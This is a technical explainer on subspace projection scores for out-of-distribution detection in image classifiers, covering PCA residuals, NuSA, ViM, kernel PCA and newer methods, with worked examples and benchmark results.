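# Subspace projection scores for out-of-distribution detection: comparing an input's features or gradients with the main directions of the training data

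## What is an out-of-distribution score?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs of a kind absent from a model's training data. Researchers call inputs of the familiar kind in-distribution (ID). An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained to sort small photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will therefore also put a photograph of a house number into one of the ten, often with high reported confidence. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

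Subspace projection scores are one family of detectors. When a trained network processes inputs similar to its training data, the vectors it computes tend to lie mostly along a few directions. These detectors find those directions from in-distribution (ID) data, then score a new input by how much of its vector lies along them.

Which inputs count as OOD is partly a matter of convention. In image classification, the usual criterion is the label. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering some forty detection methods, count a blurred photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier that knows dogs. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, require that an OOD image contain no object from any trained class, even in the background. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, note that no detector is best against every possible source of unfamiliar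 inputs. They therefore redefine the task as finding the region that ID data occupies and rejecting whatever falls outside it.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The last layer of a classifier is linear. Everything before it turns the input into a list of numbers, the feature h. The last layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W and adds an offset b, which gives one number per class, f = Wh + b. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

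p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 6, 1 and 1 give the first class a probability of about 98.7%, and so do logits of 1, −4 and −4, although the network's evidence for that class is much weaker in the second case. The exponential grows so fast that a modest difference is enough to produce a probability close to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

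*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under one condition, a ReLU network's top probability tends to 1 as almost any input is scaled up. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Scaling up an input moves it outward along a straight line, which eventually stays in a single region. In that region each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest widens without limit. The condition is that no two classes share the same linear function in that region.

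Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly cover real images, and the evidence for those is empirical. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and measured a mean confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images. The network's mean confidence on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, was 0.800. That is far too high for images that belong to none of the ten classes, but a detector can still use the difference between the two means.

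### From score to detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is any function S(x) that tends to be higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. A detector accepts x as familiar when S(x) is at least a threshold λ, and flags it otherwise. The threshold is usually set so that 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs pass. This requires no OOD data, which is an advantage because nobody can list in advance what inputs a deployed system will receive. A quantity that is higher for unfamiliar inputs, such as distance from the training data, can be negated to give a score.

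Two numbers summarise how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs. For an example of both, suppose five ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five OOD inputs score 0.65, 0.4, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input has a higher score than a random OOD input. The ID input has the higher score in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%.

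FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With five ID inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be 0.3, the lowest ID score. Three of the five OOD inputs are then accepted, so FPR95 is 60%. If the lowest ID score were 0.7 instead, AUROC would rise to 96% and FPR95 would fall to 20%.

FPR95 thus depends heavily on the worst-scoring familiar inputs, and the two measures can rank detectors differently. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compared its energy score with softmax confidence on a CIFAR-10 network. With SVHN as the OOD set, the energy score improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%.

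Most papers in this literature treat ID inputs as the positive group, as above, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it does change FPR95. Taken literally, the reversed FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is 40% instead of 60% in the ten-input example.

### The usual test sets

Researchers test detectors by pairing an ID dataset with others that should share no classes with it. The ID dataset is usually CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes), or ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes and much larger images). Common OOD sets for CIFAR networks include SVHN, Textures (close-ups of patterned surfaces), and Places (scenes). The four standard OOD sets for ImageNet come from *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021), which selected 10,000 images of 110 plant species from iNaturalist, 10,000 scenes each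 from SUN and Places, and all 5,640 images in Textures. *MOS* also found that softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 17% for networks trained on 50 ImageNet classes, compared with 77% for networks trained on all 1,000.

Some pairs of ID and OOD datasets are harder to tell apart than others. *OpenOOD* (2022), which introduced the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, defines near-OOD data as differing from the ID data only in what they depict, and far-OOD data as also differing plainly in style or domain. For a CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 is near, and SVHN, Textures and Places are far. This rule is hard to apply to ImageNet because its classes are so varied, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. They put iNaturalist and Textures in the far group. Good results on the four standard OOD sets for ImageNet may therefore not predict how well a detector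 handles near-OOD inputs.

A worse problem with the four sets is that some of their images show objects from ImageNet's own classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the popular OOD sets and found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of iNaturalist, not counting unclear images. For instance, the Places category "hayfield" overlaps with the ImageNet class "hay". A detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong, so even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 well above zero on Places. This error also affects older comparisons that average over the four sets, so small differences in those averages are not very reliable.

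### Four baseline scores

Nearly every paper on subspace scores compares them with the same few simpler ones:

- Maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the largest of the predicted probabilities.
- The energy score of Liu and colleagues is log Σ_j exp(f_j), which keeps the overall size of the logits that softmax discards.
- The nearest-neighbour score of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scales features to unit length and takes the distance to the k-th closest training feature, with a minus sign.
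- The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), takes the distance from the feature to the closest class average, again with a minus sign, and counts a deviation for more where training features vary little.

None of these scores is best on every test. On a CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues reported average FPR95 values of 57.7% for softmax probability, 38.0% for energy, 37.9% for Mahalanobis and 29.2% for nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis values ranged from 6% on iSUN, a set of scene photographs, to 84% on Places. A year later, Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking depends on the test. On ImageNet, nearest neighbours had a higher AUROC than softmax probability on far-OOD data (90.2% against 85.2%) but a lower one on near-OOD data (71.1% against 76.0%).

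The newest results change the ranking of detectors again. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) built an OOD set from 655 ImageNet validation images that human annotators had judged to belong to none of the thousand classes. The study tested 21 detectors on eight networks. For six of the networks, the best detector was a Mahalanobis-type score that first scales features to unit length. The original Mahalanobis score had been the worst method on Huang and Li's four OOD datasets in 2021. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet remains unsolved, since even the best pairing of a supervised network and a detector accepted 64.4% of the new OOD images, and no combination of model and detector in the study got below 51%.

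### The gradient of one input

Besides logits and features, which come from running the network forwards, a score can use the gradient of a loss, which comes from running it backwards. The loss measures how far the network's prediction for an input is from a target. Its gradient is a vector with one entry for each network parameter, giving how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A plain gradient descent step on that input alone would shift the parameters in exactly the opposite direction to the gradient.

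*GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the last-layer weights W as the product ehᵀ, where h is the feature vector and e is the error vector, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, e is the predicted probabilities minus the target. Suppose a three-class network predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the target is the first class, and h = (2, 1). Then e = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the gradient is a table of six numbers with rows (−0.6, −0.3), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1). Every row is a multiple of h. A ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, has 2,048 feature entries and 1,000 classes, so its last-layer gradient has about two million entries built from only 3,048 numbers. A test input has no label, so computing a gradient-based score also requires choosing a target or some other quantity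 to differentiate.

### Directions, subspaces and the projector

A cloud of points in the plane can illustrate subspace scores. The cloud is centred on the origin and stretched into a thin ellipse along the diagonal, so a point's position along the diagonal nearly determines both its coordinates. A point far off the diagonal looks out of place even if it is no further from the centre than the others. Subspace scores apply the same idea in hundreds or millions of dimensions.

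Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the main directions of a set of n ID vectors. The vectors form the columns of a matrix R, which SVD factors as R = UΣVᵀ. The columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular directions of length one. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and σᵢ² is the total squared length of the n vectors along uᵢ. V records how strongly each direction contributes to each vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average vector from every column, so its squared singular values measure variation around the average.

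A retained-variance threshold then determines k, the number of directions to keep. If the squared singular values are 80, 15, 3 and 2, the first two directions account for 95% of the total and the first three for 98%, so a threshold of 97% gives k = 3. The span of the kept directions is the principal subspace.

From here on, U holds only the k kept columns, and the projector is P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector z by Uᵀ gives its k coordinates along the kept directions, and multiplying the result by U builds a vector from those coordinates alone. For example, if the only kept direction in the plane is the diagonal u = (1, 1)/√2, then P replaces both coordinates of a point with their average. It maps (3, 1) to (2, 2), leaving a residual z − Pz of (1, −1).

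Projection and residual always meet at a right angle, because the kept directions are perpendicular to everything that P removes. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the identity on which the whole family of scores depends:

‖z‖² = ‖Pz‖² + ‖z − Pz‖²

The squared length of (3, 1) is 10, of which 8 lies along the diagonal and 2 perpendicular to it. The point (1, −3) has the same squared length, but it splits into 2 and 8, so the split distinguishes two points that length alone does not. A detector may use the projection norm ‖Pz‖, the residual length ‖z − Pz‖ (also called the reconstruction error), or the projection ratio ‖Pz‖/‖z‖, which is the cosine of the angle between z and the subspace. The ratio is 0.89 for (3, 1) and 0.45 for (1, −3). If all vectors had the same length, the three scores would rank inputs identically.

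### Few directions, and an older idea

How closely a trained network's features resemble the thin ellipse varies by layer. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) examined three layers of a CIFAR-10 network. In the layer nearest the output, features have 512 dimensions, but the training features span only 85 of them, and 29 directions capture 99.5% of the variation. Familiar inputs barely vary in the other 483 directions, so an unfamiliar input can stand out there. In the layer farthest from the output, which also has 512 dimensions, capturing 99.5% of the variation takes 463 directions and leaves 49.

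The method is older than deep learning. Karl Pearson introduced PCA in 1901, Harold Hotelling developed it further in 1933, and Heiko Hoffmann's *Kernel PCA for novelty detection* (2007) used its non-linear extension to detect novel inputs. A straight subspace fits badly when the data lie along a ring or a spiral. Kernel PCA first maps each input into a space of much higher, even infinite, dimension, where a flat subspace can correspond to a curved shape in the original data. It uses a formula called a kernel to get the inner products between mapped points without computing the map itself. Hoffmann measured novelty by the squared distance to the principal subspace in that space, and tested the method on artificial two-dimensional patterns, handwritten digits and breast-cancer cell samples.

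The hard part of this recipe, as Seleznova and colleagues observe, is choosing a map that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Hoffmann used a generic kernel. The neural-network scores take the map from the trained classifier. ViM and related scores use the feature vector, while GradOrth and related scores use the gradient. Training shapes both vectors to distinguish the known classes from one another, but not to push unknown classes out of the subspace. If an unfamiliar input's vector lies inside the subspace, it has no residual to detect.

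## How are features scored against the training data's main subspace?

The most direct score is the reconstruction error, the length of a feature's residual. Since PCA subtracts the mean μ of the training features, the detector does the same to each new feature:

e(x) = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)‖

Here I is the identity matrix, and a high value suggests an OOD input. The detector has to store only μ and the k kept directions in U, regardless of the training set's size. Ndiour and colleagues reduced 512-dimensional CIFAR-10 features to 29 directions, which requires storing about 15,000 numbers.

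Ndiour and colleagues used a second score alongside the reconstruction error. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's features inside the subspace and measured how probable a new feature's projection was. The reconstruction error can detect unfamiliar features that this score misses, because a feature can lie far outside the subspace and still project onto an ordinary point within it.

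With SVHN as the OOD set, the reconstruction error had an AUROC of 96.7% in the layer nearest the output, compared with 93.4% for softmax probability. In the middle of the three layers, its AUROC was 48.5%, slightly worse than chance. This is probably because familiar features need 239 of that layer's 256 dimensions to account for 99.5% of their variation, which leaves few directions in which an unfamiliar input could stand out. Kernel PCA raised the AUROC there to 92.4%. Ndiour and colleagues chose the settings for both versions using Tiny ImageNet, a separate image collection that stood in for OOD data.

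### Directions the classifier ignores

PCA requires training features and a choice of how many directions to keep. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) avoids both by taking the subspace from the network's weights. If there are fewer classes than feature entries, the last layer's weight matrix W maps some directions to zero. These directions form the null space of W, and moving a feature any distance along them doesn't change the logits.

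Suppose W uses the first two entries of a three-dimensional feature and ignores the third. The features (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 3) then produce the same logits, so no score computed from logits can tell them apart. Null Space Analysis (NuSA) can, because it uses a projection ratio:

NuSA(x) = ‖P_W h‖ / ‖h‖, with P_W = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

P_W projects onto the span of the rows of W, which contains every direction perpendicular to the null space. The ratio is 1 for (2, 1, 0) and 0.60 for (2, 1, 3), and a low ratio suggests an outlier. Computing it requires storing only W, which the classifier already has.

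Cook and colleagues also added the ratio to the training loss so that the network would learn to separate familiar inputs from others. As printed, the loss is lower when familiar images have a low ratio, although a low ratio is supposed to indicate an outlier at test time. For each of the 252 ways to choose five CIFAR-10 classes, they trained small networks on features from those classes and used the other five classes as outliers. NuSA performed better than several general-purpose outlier detectors but worse than three others, including one based on nearest neighbours.

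Taking the subspace from the weights has two drawbacks. First, if there are at least as many classes as feature entries, W generally has no null space and the ratio is 1 for every input. This happens with ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, which has 768 feature entries for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Second, the classifier may not use all the directions in which familiar features vary. A ten-class layer uses at most ten directions, but the CIFAR-10 training features of Ndiour and colleagues spanned 85, so a familiar image can have a sizeable component in the null space.

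*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of subspace on an ImageNet network. With Textures as the OOD set, the residual from a subspace of training features had an AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 95.5% for NuSA.

### ViM: the residual as an extra class

Neither the residual nor NuSA accounts for which class an input resembles. ViM (virtual-logit matching) adds this information by turning the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class that stands for "none of the known classes". It works in five steps.

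1. **Shift the origin.** Because of the last layer's offset b, even a zero feature has some non-zero logits. ViM calculates the point o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, and replaces h with h − o. The logits are then simply W(h − o). If there are more classes than feature entries, an exact solution generally doesn't exist and the pseudo-inverse gives the closest one.
2. **Find the principal subspace.** ViM takes the shifted features of 200,000 training images and keeps their D leading directions. Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for features with more than 1,500 entries and to 512 for shorter ones.
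3. **Take the residual.** Let ρ be the length of the part of h − o that lies outside this subspace.
4. **Match the scales.** A softmax is very sensitive to the size of its inputs, so ViM multiplies ρ by a constant α, which is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length. The product αρ is the virtual logit.
5. **Apply softmax.** ViM appends αρ to the real logits. The softmax probability of the extra class is the score, and a high value suggests an OOD input.

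For example, suppose the largest logit averages 12 on training images and the residual length averages 4, so that α = 3. An input with logits 12, 3 and 1 and a residual of 3 gets a virtual logit of 9 and a ViM score of about 5%. If the residual grows to 5, the virtual logit becomes 15 and the score rises to 95%. The score also rises to 95% if the residual stays at 3 but the largest logit drops from 12 to 6. A high score, which suggests that the input is out-of-distribution, can therefore come from a large residual or from small logits.

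A little algebra shows how the two combine. Passing the ViM probability through an increasing function doesn't change how it ranks inputs, and one such function turns it into

αρ − log Σ_j exp(f_j)

The second term is the energy score, so ViM ranks inputs by the scaled residual minus the energy score.

The two terms catch different inputs because moving a feature along the null space of W doesn't change the logits, and moving it within the principal subspace doesn't change the residual. For instance, a feature halfway between two clusters of training features may have no residual, but its largest logit will usually be lower than that of a feature inside either cluster.

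Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on BiT, a variant of the ResNet architecture trained on ImageNet. Their OOD sets include OpenImage-O, which has 17,632 varied images that people checked one by one, and ImageNet-O, which has 2,000 images selected because they fool detectors. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| OOD set | Energy alone | Residual alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.8 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
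| Textures | 81.1 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| iNaturalist | 84.5 | 76.8 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 63.6 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Average | 78.5 | 84.1 | 90.9 |

The residual does much better than energy on Textures, whose close-ups of surfaces look like none of the objects in ImageNet. Energy does better on iNaturalist, whose plants resemble things the network was trained on. The average residual lengths fit this explanation, at 8.16 on Textures and 4.65 on iNaturalist, the lowest of the four sets. ViM, which combines the two scores, beats both of them on every set, although two other detectors beat ViM on iNaturalist. The result on ImageNet-O may make the residual look better than it is, since a set chosen to fool detectors is likely to be especially hard for those that rely on the network's confidence.

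Combining energy and the residual helped less on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on a much larger set of images, where energy alone averaged 94.9%, the residual 92.9% and ViM 96.2%. Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying α by various factors. Some factors helped on particular OOD sets, but none was clearly better overall than the original rule, which needs no OOD data.

ViM has to store o, α and a set of directions. For features with 2,048 entries, the directions contain about two million numbers, roughly the size of the last layer.

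### Why familiar inputs can have long residuals

ViM did less well on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50. *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported an average FPR95 of 61.8% for ViM on Huang and Li's four OOD sets, against 58.4% for the energy score alone, so adding the residual made detection slightly worse.

Their analysis of the reconstruction error suggests why. They wrote it as a product:

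e(x) = ‖h − μ‖ · sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the centred feature h − μ and its projection onto the subspace. Familiar features tend to have a smaller θ, but they also tend to be farther from the mean, and the two effects cancel. For example, a familiar feature at distance 20 from the mean with sin θ = 0.4 has an error of 8. An unfamiliar one at distance 14 with sin θ = 0.55 has an error of 7.7, so it looks more familiar despite its larger angle.

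Guan and colleagues confirmed the difference in distance on all four OOD sets. They estimated that the mean squared distance from μ was at least 393 for ImageNet images, at most 388 for Textures and at most 334 for Places. They did not explain why familiar features vary more.

Their remedy is to divide the error by the length of the feature, which gives the regularised reconstruction error:

r(x) = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)‖ / ‖h‖

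This is close to sin θ but not identical, because the denominator is the length of h before centring. On its own, r still separated ID from OOD inputs only weakly. Guan and colleagues therefore used it to discount an existing score, most often energy:

S(x) = (1 − r(x)) · log Σ_j exp(f_j)

An input with an energy score of 12 and an r of 0.3 gets a final score of 8.4. Unlike ViM, this formula has no constant to match the scales of its two parts. It requires a positive energy score, because discounting a negative one would raise it. For ResNet-50, the detector stores μ and 256 directions, about a quarter of what ViM stores.

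On ResNet-50, the discount lowered the average FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 49.5%. Most of the improvement came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 53.7% to 29.3%; on Places it fell only from 64.9% to 64.1%. The discount helped more when combined with ReAct, which caps unusually large feature entries before computing the energy score. It lowered ReAct's average FPR95 from 31.4% to 18.7%. The gains were less consistent for small images. On a CIFAR-10 network, the discount raised the energy score's AUROC from 93.9% to 94.9% but slightly worsened its FPR95, from 24.7% to 25.2%.

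### Kernel PCA

Guan and colleagues divided by the feature's length after finding the subspace, but Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) did so beforehand in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their simpler method, CoP, scales every feature to unit length, runs PCA on the scaled training features and uses the ordinary reconstruction error. Scaling to unit length is the feature map of the cosine kernel, since the inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them.

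The order matters because the mean and the subspace are then also computed from scaled features. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an extended version of the work, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain the benefit by its effect on centring. PCA subtracts the mean of the ID features from the features of every input, including OOD inputs whose features have a quite different typical length and therefore a different mean. Scaling puts all features on a sphere, where the two means are much closer.

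Scaling alone leaves the subspace flat, which is a problem when familiar features form separate clusters. Suppose two classes have features near (1, 0) and (0, 1). Leaving centring aside, their span is the whole plane, so a feature at (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the classes on the unit circle, has no residual. The second method, CoRP, therefore applies a Gaussian kernel to the unit vectors:

k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

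The kernel is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that γ controls. Distant features therefore become nearly perpendicular in the kernel's space. With γ = 3, the halfway point has an inner product of only 0.17 with each of the two classes, and about 94% of its squared length lies outside their span.

Fang and colleagues took both ideas, scaling features to unit length and using the distances between them, from the nearest-neighbour score. They wanted to keep the useful parts of that score without storing and searching the whole training set.

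Exact kernel PCA would defeat this purpose. It needs the kernel value for every pair of training images, which for ImageNet means a table of about 1.6 trillion numbers. The space that belongs to the Gaussian kernel also has infinitely many dimensions, so no computer can write out the mapped vectors. CoRP instead uses random Fourier features, an approximation with M entries of the form

φ_i(a) = √(2/M) · cos(ω_iᵀa + u_i)

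The detector draws each entry of the vector ω_i from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2γ, and each u_i uniformly between 0 and 2π. In the inner product of φ(a) and φ(b), the random shifts u_i average out and leave the average of cos(ω_iᵀ(a − b)). The expected value of that cosine is exp(−γ‖a − b‖²). With enough entries in φ, the inner product therefore comes close to the kernel, and ordinary PCA on the mapped vectors approximates kernel PCA. Fang and colleagues used 4,096 entries for ResNet-50.

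CoRP takes far less memory and time than the nearest-neighbour score. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score had to store about 20 GiB of training features and took 16 milliseconds per input. CoRP stored 29 MiB and took less than a tenth of a millisecond, not counting the time to compute the feature itself.

In the 2025 paper, Fang and colleagues replaced the random entries with similarities to 2,048 selected training features, called landmarks. This is the Nyström method, which rescales the similarities so that inner products again approximate the kernel. They chose the training images with the lowest energy scores as landmarks because they reasoned that these lie near the edge of the familiar region. The next table gives their results for ResNet-50, averaged over Huang and Li's four OOD sets.

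| Mapping before PCA | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 57.5 |
| Gaussian kernel only, random features | 94.9 | 50.6 |
| Unit length (CoP) | 58.4 | 83.9 |
| Unit length, then Gaussian, random features (CoRP) | 48.6 | 87.5 |
| Unit length, then Gaussian, low-energy landmarks | 38.2 | 91.0 |

Scaling to unit length gives the largest improvement, and the Gaussian kernel is useless without it. The gain in the last row comes from the choice of landmarks. Picking landmarks uniformly at random gave an FPR95 of 49.9%, about the same as CoRP, and picking those with the highest energy scores gave 58.2%. Energy is a function of the logits, so the best version of kernel PCA, like ViM, performs well partly because it uses information from outside the feature subspace.

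The results behind the averages differ widely between OOD sets. CoRP had an FPR95 of 9.0% on Textures but 72.8% on Places. With the landmarks, FPR95 fell to 57.4% on Places but rose to 13.2% on Textures.

Kernel PCA requires choosing γ, and the landmark version is especially sensitive to that choice. If γ is too large, every input becomes perpendicular to every other, and if it is too small, the method turns back into ordinary PCA. The advantage over simple scores also depends on the network. On ViT-B/16, energy alone had a lower average FPR95 (41.0%) than CoRP (51.3%) or the landmark version (41.9%).

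### Designs from 2025 and 2026

All the methods since NuSA need access to training features, which an organisation may be unable to share for privacy reasons. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the model's weights instead, like NuSA. Their method, ClaFR, applies SVD to the last layer's weight matrix, without using any training images, and keeps the leading directions in feature space until their singular values add up to about 90% of the total. The score is the length of the feature's projection onto these directions, and a low value suggests an OOD input.

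The paper describes this score as a reconstruction error, but the two are interchangeable only if all features have the same length. The published algorithm scales the feature to unit length in its first step, although its last line uses the symbol for the unscaled feature. With the scaling, the score is a projection ratio.

ClaFR therefore differs from NuSA only in leaving the weakest directions that W uses out of its subspace. This removes one of NuSA's drawbacks, because some directions remain outside the subspace even when W has no null space. But it doesn't help with familiar variation that the classifier ignores.

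On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, ClaFR stored 12 MiB and had an average FPR95 of 41.8% over five OOD sets. The best of the ten other methods had 48.8%. NuSA was not among them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the truncation contributes, though ClaFR worked consistently well for thresholds between about 80% and 95%.

Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, return to a subspace of training features but measure the residual differently. Their method, P-OCS, centres the feature, leaves its projection unchanged and multiplies the coordinates of its residual by a random matrix A. This matrix mixes a random rotation with random rescaling. The score is the distance that the feature moves, added up over T repetitions. With T = 1, which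 Huang and colleagues found sufficient, it is

s(x) = ‖(A − I)U⊥ᵀ(h − μ)‖

The columns of U⊥ are the directions outside the principal subspace. Without the factor A − I, P-OCS would be the plain reconstruction error. With it, P-OCS is a randomly weighted residual length. The algorithm draws a new A for each input, so the same image can get different scores on different runs.

The formula gives no clear reason why random weights should improve detection, and the experiments don't settle whether they do. Huang and colleagues compared P-OCS with softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, each combined with ReAct, but not with the plain residual. On skin images, they report an AUROC of 100% with one repetition and 99.8% with none. But with no repetitions, their formula gives every input a score of zero, which would mean an AUROC of 50%. The 99.8% must therefore come from some other score. If that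 score was the plain residual, the perturbation raised AUROC by only 0.2 percentage points on these images.

A more substantial change is to train the network so that unfamiliar features leave the subspace. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with the help of auxiliary outliers, a collection of images that stand in for OOD data during training. Their method, RecOE, learns one subspace for familiar features and another for the outliers. It scales each feature to unit length and computes two squared reconstruction errors, E_in for the familiar subspace and E_aux for the outlier subspace, each relative to its own mean. The score is their difference:

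S(x) = E_aux(x) − E_in(x)

A familiar input should fit the first subspace well and the second one badly, which gives a high score. RecOE fine-tunes the network and adjusts both subspaces together, adding three terms to the usual classification loss. The first term rewards a small error for each group in its own subspace. The second penalises any feature whose error in the opposite subspace is below a set margin, and the third penalises directions that the two subspaces share. Training starts with a few directions per subspace and gradually adds more, to limit the harm from poorly estimated directions early on.

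At test time, RecOE needs to store only two sets of directions and two means. Shen and colleagues report clear gains over recent methods that also train with outliers. But unlike ViM and kernel PCA, RecOE requires retraining the classifier and finding suitable outlier images, so a direct comparison with those two methods would favour RecOE.

The outliers also influence which inputs the score can detect. An OOD input unlike any of them may fit neither subspace, so both errors are large and their difference is close to zero. The plain reconstruction error would flag such an input, but RecOE flags it only if nearly all familiar inputs score well above zero.

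## Which linear-algebra choices change the result?

All the feature scores described so far measure how well a vector fits a subspace. Different measures of fit can rank the same inputs differently.

Suppose the principal subspace is the plane of the first two axes, so the projector P sets a feature's third coordinate to zero. The table compares a typical familiar input with three unfamiliar ones.

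| Input | Feature | Projection norm | Residual length | Projection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (4, 3, 0.5) | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | (4, 3, 3) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.86 |
| C | (0.6, 0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

A lies entirely in the plane but is much shorter than the familiar feature. Only the projection norm flags it; by the other two measures, A fits better than the familiar feature. B has the same projection as the familiar feature, so the projection norm misses it, but its large third coordinate gives it a long residual and a lower ratio. C points 45 degrees away from the plane, and the ratio flags it clearly. Its residual is barely longer than the familiar feature's because C is so short. C also has a low projection norm, but so would any vector of length 0.85, whatever its direction.

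The measures disagree because they treat length differently. If q is the projection ratio, then

‖Ph‖ = ‖h‖ · q and ‖h − Ph‖ = ‖h‖ · √(1 − q²)

Shrinking a feature vector without changing its direction leaves q unchanged but shortens both the projection and the residual. A shorter projection suggests that the input is OOD, while a shorter residual suggests that it is familiar. If OOD inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors, this difference in length makes them easier to detect with the projection norm and harder to detect with the residual norm.

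*NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) uses the projection ratio, which GradPCA also applies to gradients. On the ImageNet transformer SwinV2, the ratio alone had an average FPR95 of 62.4% over five OOD sets, compared with 72.7% for the residual. The gap was smaller on ViT-B/16, at 33.8% against 37.7%. Part of the ratio's advantage may come from tuning, because Ben Ammar and colleagues tuned the number of directions for the ratio but used the ViM paper's number for the residual. The full NECO score multiplies the ratio by the largest logit, which lowers FPR95 to 59.2% on SwinV2 and 27.5% on ViT-B/16.

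### Where to put the origin

Every subspace score measures features from some origin, and the choice of origin can change the subspace completely. PCA puts the origin at the mean of the training features, while SVD of the raw features leaves it at zero.

Suppose three familiar features are (10, −1), (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the detector keeps one direction. Their squared lengths sum to 302, of which 300 lies along the first axis, so SVD keeps the first axis. PCA first subtracts the mean, (10, 0), which leaves variation only along the second axis, so PCA keeps the second axis. An unfamiliar feature at (2, 0) then has a residual of 0 under SVD and 8 under PCA.

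Real features often resemble this example. The last features of a ResNet are averages of ReLU outputs, so they have no negative entries and their mean μ is far from zero. SVD keeps the leading eigenvectors of the average of hhᵀ, which equals the covariance matrix plus μμᵀ. If μ is large, μμᵀ dominates and the first uncentred direction is close to μ. A feature that shrinks towards zero along that direction then leaves almost no residual.

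Centring also changes what a retained-variance threshold measures. Suppose the squared length of the mean is nine times the total variance, and the first uncentred direction points exactly along the mean. The mean then accounts for 90% of the total squared length, so a 97% threshold is met once the kept directions cover 70% of the variation around the mean. PCA, which centres the data first, keeps 97% of that variation at the same threshold.

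In ViM, Wang and colleagues use a third origin, the point o that absorbs the last layer's offset b, and don't subtract the mean afterwards. Since o depends only on the classifier's weights and offset, it need not be near the training features. If b is zero, o is also zero, and ViM's subspace is the uncentred one.

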